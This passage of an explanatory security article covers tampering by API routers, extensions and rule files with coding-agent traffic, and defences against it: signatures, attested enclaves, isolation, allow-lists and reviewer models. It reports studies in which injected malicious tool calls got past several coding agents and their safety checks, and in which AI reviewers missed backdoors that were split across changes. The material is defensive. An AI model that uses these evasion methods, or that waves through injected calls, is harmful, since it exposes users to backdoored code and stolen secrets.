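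The researchers showed the readers the altered prompt, which gave them one advantage over a real user. The readers still identified the marker in only 30% to 40% of their judgements of the concealed versions.

### What static analysis and a second AI reviewer add

Static analysis tools examine code without running it, usually by looking for known dangerous patterns. They are most useful against weaknesses that look like ordinary mistakes, which human readers tend to miss. For example, a tool can have rules for detecting unsafe database queries or outdated encryption modes.

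These tools make many errors, though. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026), only 65% of the reports from Semgrep and 61% of those from CodeQL, two widely used tools, matched the correct labels. An attacker can also hide a weakness from them. Yan and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite vulnerable code until it passed three static analysis tools, then kept the versions that also passed two others.

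Static analysis is less suited to detecting out-of-place commands. It can show that a program contacts a server but not whether the user wanted it to. If the program loads a malicious package, a scan of the program covers only the line that loads the package. Other tools scan the packages themselves, but *CHASE* cites a survey in which the people who run package registries named false alarms as a major obstacle to automatic scanning.

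A second AI model can take a program's purpose into account. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which seven models consistently found more security defects than leading static analysis tools. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026), Claude Code consistently identified common vulnerabilities in a set of AI-written scripts, all of which had vulnerabilities.

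Deliberately hidden flaws are harder for AI reviewers to find too. In 2024, Yan and colleagues took 30 weaknesses they had disguised well enough to get past GPT-4 and tried them on two other models. Llama 3 missed 29 and Gemini Advanced missed 25. Those models are now old, but newer ones also miss many flaws. In *PRWeaver*, Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026) planted 208 working attacks in ten open-source projects and tested six combinations of review tool and model on them. The reviewers detected 42% to 79% of the attacks when each came as a single change, but only 29% to 69% when the researchers split each attack into parts, mixed the parts with genuine changes and wrote descriptions that made both seem reasonable.

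In one case, the planted changes let a stolen login cookie keep working after the user reset their password. The AI reviewer described the changes correctly but did not flag them, because it treated them as a deliberate trade-off between security and convenience. The best reviewer used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the leading models of late 2026 may well do better. The detection rates also don't account for false alarms.

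An AI reviewer should be best at catching out-of-place commands if it has the user's original request. With only the code, it can't check whether the user asked for a network connection. A backdoor in a package is harder to catch, because the reviewer would have to examine the package's own code before anyone installs it.

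## What protects a user who does not read the code?

Someone who never reads generated code can avoid dishonest routers by connecting directly to the provider. They can also limit the damage from a backdoor by running the code where it has access to little of value. Neither measure proves that a particular request arrived intact. A digital signature could prove this, but only if it covered both the request and the answer, and no major provider appears to offer one.

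### A shorter path to the provider

If the user connects directly to the provider, no router, reseller or gateway can change the request or the answer. The user loses the benefits of the router, however, and a direct connection may not be possible where the provider doesn't sell access.

*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* advises people who need a router to choose one whose operator they have an independent reason to trust, such as a contract or a jurisdiction where they could enforce one. Marketplace reviews don't qualify, because a router that behaves well for its first 50 requests could collect plenty of good ones.

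Users who connect directly to the provider also need to make sure the connection stays direct. Luo and colleagues looked at the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter. Of the 25 agents and interfaces where a custom address would make sense, 23 let users supply their own key or address. Checking the address is therefore worthwhile after following a setup guide or opening someone else's project. A company can also set up a firewall that lets its agents send model requests only to the provider's own domain, so that a changed address causes an error instead of rerouting requests unnoticed.

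None of this stops a browser extension or editor add-on from changing the text before it leaves the user's device. The simplest protection is to remove any extensions or add-ons that can read prompts, or to use a separate browser profile with no extensions. Custom Instructions and downloaded rule files are also worth checking. They are in ordinary language, so a user who can't program can read them, but a planted instruction may look like a normal project requirement.

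### Why a signature on the answer is not enough

A digital signature lets anyone check who produced a message and whether it has changed since. The provider holds a private key, sk, and publishes a matching public key, pk. It uses sk to compute a signature σ for a message. Anyone with pk can then check σ against the message, and the check fails if the message has changed.

Liu and colleagues proposed that providers sign their tool calls in this way, much as email systems sign messages to prove which domain sent them. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, the signature would cover the model's name, the tool, its arguments, the reason the model stopped and a random number from the client. That would expose an altered answer, but the list does not include the request. If an intermediary changes the request instead, the following happens:

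1. The client sends q.
2. The intermediary replaces q with q' and forwards it, leaving the client's random number in place.
3. The provider runs the model on q' and gets y = M(q').
4. The provider signs y and the random number, giving σ.
5. The intermediary passes y and σ back unchanged.
6. The client checks σ against y, and the check succeeds.

The check succeeds because the provider did produce y, but the signature doesn't prove that y answers q.

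This gap is easy to overlook. *The AIDP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 3 August 2026) proposed a signature covering the answer, the provider's name, the model and the time, but not the request. Four days later, a revised version, *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (2026), added a hash of the request. It explained that an intermediary could otherwise replace the request with its own text and relay a validly signed answer that passed every check. Both are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, not standards.

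### Signing the request together with the answer

A hash is a short fingerprint of a text. Changing even one character gives a different hash, and nobody has a practical way to find two texts with the same one under a modern function such as SHA-256. If H is the hash function, r the request that the provider received and n the client's random number, the provider can compute

σ = Sign(sk, (n, H(r), H(y))).

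The client keeps H(q), the hash of the request it sent, and compares it with H(r). If an intermediary substituted q' for q, then r = q' and the two hashes differ.

The intermediary has few ways around this. It can't replace H(q') with H(q) without invalidating the signature. It could send both requests and get two signed answers, but it can't combine the hash from one with the answer from the other. If it reused an old answer, n would be wrong. Removing the signature works only if the client accepts unsigned answers, so the client has to know in advance that this provider signs. The client also needs to get pk from somewhere the intermediary doesn't control, such as the provider's own website, because a reseller that supplies the client software could otherwise supply its own key.

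Even honest routers often reorder a message's fields or change its spacing, which changes the hash but not the meaning. Luo and colleagues' scheme, sign-c, therefore hashes a standard form of the message that ignores these differences. For an answer, this form keeps the tool calls and the reason the model stopped. In their tests, sign-c rejected every answer that had been tampered with and none of the 694 in which only the field order and spacing had changed. The 694 answers did not include other formatting changes, so a router that translates between providers' formats might still cause false rejections. Sign-c added a median of 2.97 milliseconds to model calls that typically took about 18 seconds.

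Sign-c also covers the request. Software on the user's machine signs each outgoing request, and a component at the provider's end rejects any altered request before the model reads it. Checking at this point is better than comparing afterwards, because the model never writes the backdoored program. However, the reported tests concern altered answers, and the paper defines the standard form for tool calls more clearly than for requests. If the form for requests left out the user's words, the check would miss a change to them.

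Protection also depends on which part of the answer the signature covers. Sign-c leaves ordinary text unsigned unless someone extends it, so it would not protect a person who copies the photo script out of a chat reply. Flores's two sample formats for streamed answers cover the text but not the tool-call arguments that a coding agent runs.

### Where comparing requests fails

Comparing hashes detects only changes made between the client's calculation and the provider's. If a browser extension changes q to q' before the client computes the hash, both the client and the provider compute H(q'), and the hashes match. A poisoned rule file passes the check for the same reason. Custom Instructions that an attacker has saved in a stolen account also pass, because the service adds them after the request arrives. Flores acknowledges that the hash proves nothing about what the provider does with the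 request afterwards.

Services that rewrite prompts and company gateways that add standing instructions cause false alarms, because the hashes differ every time. Flores's draft therefore has the client report a mismatch without refusing the answer. This is reasonable for compatibility, but users would soon give a warning on every request as little attention as a routine permission prompt.

Guan (2026), in *AEX*, suggests a way to separate expected changes from unexpected ones. Each trusted intermediary signs a receipt that links the hash of the request it received to the hash of the request it sent on. If h₀ is the hash of the original request, the receipts form a chain

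h₀ → h₁ → … → hₖ,

where hₖ is the hash of the request that the model finally answered. A change without a receipt breaks the chain. The client can also exempt some fields, such as tracking numbers, from the comparison. Exempting the field that holds the system prompt would let an intermediary add instructions there.

A receipt shows who changed the request but not whether the change was harmless. A dishonest prompt-improvement service could sign a receipt for a rewrite that adds a request for a backdoor, and the client would see only two hashes. Someone would have to read the rewrite to judge it. The receipt would still be useful after an attack for identifying the service that made the change.

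### Does any provider sign its answers?

In April 2026, Liu and colleagues found no major provider that signed its tool calls, and in October *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* still described such signatures as missing. Several smaller services document signatures or signed receipts, some of which cover the request, so Flores's August claim to know of no provider that signed its responses is too sweeping.

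Phala's gateway runs in secure hardware and issues a signed receipt with separate hashes of the request it received and the answer it returned. Ordinary client software doesn't check the receipt, so the user needs Phala's verifier or its proxy program. Eigen Labs' *Verify Signature* describes a signature over the model's name, the prompt and the output. The service joins these parts without separators, so the signature alone doesn't determine where the prompt ends and the output begins, an ambiguity that Phala's separate hashes avoid.

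A user can easily get less protection from signatures than the word suggests. OpenGradient's *Verify Attestation* page checks that an answer came from approved hardware, but comparing the signed hashes with the request and answer is optional. With the option described in 0G's *Verifiable Execution*, the router checks the provider's signature for the user, but a dishonest router could falsely report that the check had succeeded.

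The reseller NanoGPT normally rebuilds answers before passing them on, so they no longer match the signed receipt. Users can request the exact original, but then the service no longer repairs faulty tool calls or tries other providers. A July proposal, *AIR v1* (2026), would give receipts from secure hardware a common format. That could help agents check receipts automatically, which matters because someone who doesn't read code is unlikely to check signatures by hand.

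### Routers in attested secure hardware

In June 2026, Xie and colleagues proposed a router called AEGIS that needs no cooperation from providers. It handles the readable text inside an enclave, a part of a computer that the processor isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operator's own software. It works as follows:

1. The operator publishes the source code of the program that will run in the enclave. Anyone can build the program and compute its measurement, a hash of the finished result.
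2. The user's software stores the measurement of the version it trusts.
3. Before sending a request, the software asks the enclave for a statement, signed by the hardware, of what it is running. If the measurement is wrong, the software sends nothing.
4. The encrypted connection from the user's machine ends inside the enclave, which forwards the request unchanged to an address from a fixed list.
5. The enclave returns the answer unchanged over the same protected connection.

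Logins, billing and the choice of account stay outside the enclave. The operator can see the size and timing of messages but can't read or change them.

Xie and colleagues tried the four kinds of attack that Liu and colleagues described: altered commands, swapped packages, attacks that wait for a trigger, and theft of secrets. All four succeeded on an ordinary router and failed on AEGIS. The tests had no separate category for altered requests, but AEGIS's design covers them because its enclave forwards each request byte for byte.

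AEGIS adds little delay compared with the model calls, which took about a second. For a short request, it added a median of 5.7 milliseconds, compared with 3.7 for the same relay program running without an enclave. The delay rose to 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request and 183 for four megabytes. Opening a session took another 12 milliseconds.

It is harder to know whether the approved program is trustworthy. The hardware proves only which program is running, so someone still has to read the source code, of which 851 lines need review. When the researchers planted ten faults in a small test version, Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. Users who skip a 50-line script won't read 851 lines of networking code, but a public log records every approved version, so one careful review can serve everyone who uses that version.

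AEGIS protects only its own part of the path. The researchers tested it with three services, and one of them, OpenRouter, is itself an intermediary that receives the request as readable text. The researchers also exclude physical attacks on the hardware. Adoption may be the greatest obstacle, since a dishonest operator has no reason to install such a system. Users would have to refuse routers that lack it, but many users chose their router for its price.

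Other routers already run in secure hardware. Xie and colleagues criticise them because the client can check the hardware only after sending the request. Phala's current instructions put the check before the request, but only for users of its verification software.

### Limiting what the code can do

Isolation protects the user however the backdoor got into the program. The photo script needs only one folder of pictures, so the user could run it in a container or virtual machine that holds a copy of that folder, with no network connection and no saved passwords. If the script tried to install a remote-access package, the download would fail, and the original pictures would survive even if it deleted the copies.

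Running the code on an isolated machine reduces L, the loss in the earlier calculation if nobody spots a backdoor. With the invented figures used there, moving the script from a machine with personal passwords to an empty one cuts L from $20,000 to $500. Reading the code raises the chance of spotting a backdoor, but it takes time for every new program, whereas the user can set up an isolated machine once and reuse it.

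Isolation involves several separate restrictions, and each leaves something open:

| Restriction | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Access to one folder only | Theft or damage elsewhere on the machine | Damage inside that folder |
| No stored passwords or keys | Use of the owner's other accounts | Misuse of anything the task itself needs |
| No network, or approved addresses only | Sending data out and fetching more code | Misuse of an approved address |
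| Approved packages only | Installing an attacker's lookalike | A compromised version of an approved package |

Some programs need the access that a backdoor would use. *Network-Level Guardrails against Supply-Chain Vulnerabilities in Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that permission and isolation systems depend on someone writing the right rules in advance and miss a malicious tool that stays within those rules. For example, a photo uploader needs network access and a password for the photo service, and a backdoor in it could misuse both.

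Isolation also gives little protection against planted weaknesses, which become dangerous only after the program leaves the container, for example when its owner puts it on a public server. Someone who builds software for other people therefore still needs a security review before release.

A router can copy any password the agent puts in a prompt, even if no generated code ever runs, so withholding passwords from the program is not enough. The safest arrangement is to keep secrets out of any folder the agent reads and to replace any that have passed through a router that may be untrustworthy.

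### Filtering commands before they run

Liu and colleagues tested three defences that a user can install without help from a provider. An allow-list blocked any command that downloaded from an unapproved address or installed an unapproved package. An anomaly detector scored each command for suspicious features. A log kept a record of requests and answers for later investigation. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* gives these results:

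| Defence | Altered commands | Swapped packages | Attacks that wait for a trigger | Harmless commands stopped or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow-list | 100% blocked | 100% blocked | Not measured | 1.0% |
| Anomaly detector | 89.0% flagged | 50.0% flagged | 50.9% flagged | 6.7% |
| Log | Recorded only | Recorded only | Recorded only | None |

The allow-list got its perfect score against artificial attacks by someone who didn't know about the list. When the researchers assumed an attacker who knew about it and used an approved address or a file already on the machine, every attack got through. An allow-list is still worth having because it stops crude attacks and rarely interferes with normal work. But it has to cover packages as well as addresses, since an attacker's lookalike package can come from the same registry as the genuine one.

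The anomaly detector flagged 6.7% of harmless commands, which would be a serious problem if malicious commands were rare. If one command in 10,000 were malicious, the detector would raise about 750 false alarms for every altered command it caught. Tuning it to flag only 1% of harmless commands reduced its detection of altered commands to 43.5%, and it then caught almost no swapped packages.

A filter can also fail in a way that lets commands through. In Claude Code, users can add a hook, a small program that checks each command before it runs. If the hook crashes or times out, the command continues through the normal permission process, and under auto-approval it runs. A mistyped file name can disable the hook without warning. A user who relies on a hook should test it with a command it should block.

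#### The SIDEL study

In July 2026, *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* reported the broadest test so far of how coding agents handle altered answers. In its test system, SIDEL, a router inserts one malicious tool call into an otherwise normal session. The researchers wrote 400 such calls, 100 each for running malicious code, planting bugs, stealing private data and tampering with a project's packages. They tried each call on three real programming tasks, for 1,200 runs in each setting.

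Without added defences, Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode blocked none of the malicious calls, either in their most permissive modes or in the more restricted and automatically reviewed modes that the researchers tried. Claude Code's planning mode is supposed to be read-only, but it enforces this through instructions to the model, so a router that inserts a tool call after the model has answered bypasses the restriction.

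The researchers left out Claude Code's manual mode, so the 0% rate does not include people answering permission prompts. They also used only three tasks. Still, the agents differ considerably in design, so their identical results suggest that none checks where a tool call came from. Users would have had little sign of trouble, because the share of tasks that Claude Code completed fell by only 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points in a comparison of four models.

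The researchers then added two defences to Claude Code. An allow-list of addresses and packages stopped 31% to 44% of the malicious calls, depending on how the router inserted them. A second model that reviewed each call stopped 39% to 64%, depending on the insertion method and on which of four models did the reviewing.

These defences also blocked harmless calls, which made up 30% to 44% of the calls the allow-list blocked and 9% to 53% of those the reviewing models blocked. These percentages are not comparable with Liu and colleagues' false-alarm rates, which are shares of all harmless commands, not of blocked ones.

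#### Why the allow-lists scored so differently

An allow-list protects mainly against code that downloads something or sends data out. Liu and colleagues' allow-list stopped every simple attack, while SIDEL's stopped fewer than half, probably because the attacks differed. Liu and colleagues tested downloads and package installations, which an allow-list checks. A quarter of SIDEL's malicious calls planted bugs, which usually involve no outside address or package.

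The reviewing models also never checked calls that edited an existing file, including 49 of the 400 malicious calls. Reviewing edits would close that gap but wouldn't guarantee detection, because an altered line of code can be ordinary code. Luo and colleagues tried seven content-based defences on altered programming answers, and the best caught 30% in one set of tasks and 9% in another.

Neither study tested these filters against altered requests. An allow-list should work about equally well, because the command is the same whether a router inserted it or the model wrote it. A reviewing model might do better if it has the user's original request, since it may flag a package the user didn't ask for. It might do worse if tampering on the user's device has already changed the request, because the package will then look like something the user wanted.

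#### When the safety check uses the same router

In the SIDEL study, the agents' built-in safety checks went through the same router as their other traffic, so a dishonest router could change the question the reviewing model receives or turn its "block" into "allow". Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, but that figure depends on the verdict arriving unaltered.

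The study doesn't show whether the built-in checks failed because the router interfered with them or because they missed the malicious calls. The reviewers added in the study stopped 39% to 64% of those calls and connected directly to the provider. They also used different models and instructions from the built-in checks, so the direct connection alone may not explain the improvement. Still, a check that depends on a router can't be relied on to detect that router's tampering.

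Someone who uses a router to save money could pay for a direct connection just for the safety check. If none is available, the check has to run on the user's own machine, as an allow-list or a small downloaded model. Signed verdicts would also work if the signature covered both the question and the reply, just as a signed answer needs to cover the request.

### What each protection covers

The table's columns for altered requests and answers cover changes made between the user's device and the provider. The last column covers changes to the prompt or answer made on the device itself by an extension, add-on or file.

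| Protection | Altered request | Altered answer | Tampering on the user's device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct connection with a fixed address | Prevents it | Prevents it | No protection |
| Removing extensions and add-ons that can read prompts | No protection | No protection | Prevents it for whatever the user removes |
| Signature on the answer only | No protection | Detects it in the parts that the signature covers | No protection |
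| Signature on the answer and a hash of the request | Detects it if the client compares the hashes | Detects it in the parts that the signature covers | No protection if the change comes before hashing or after verification |
| Router in attested secure hardware | Prevents it at that router | Prevents it at that router | No protection |
| Isolation, with no stored passwords and a restricted network | Limits immediate damage, but not planted weaknesses | Limits immediate damage, but not planted weaknesses | Limits what the generated code can do, but not what a malicious add-on can do |
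| Allow-list of addresses and packages | Untested, but should stop some commands | Stopped 31% to 44% in SIDEL | May stop some commands, unless the attacker can edit the list |
| Model review over a direct connection | Untested | Stopped 39% to 64% in SIDEL | Untested, and the reviewer may see only the altered request |
| Built-in model review through the same router | Unreliable, because the router can alter the review | Stopped none in SIDEL | Untested |
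| Log on the user's machine | Helps an investigation if the provider also has a record | Helps an investigation if the provider also has a record | Little help if the log records only the altered text |
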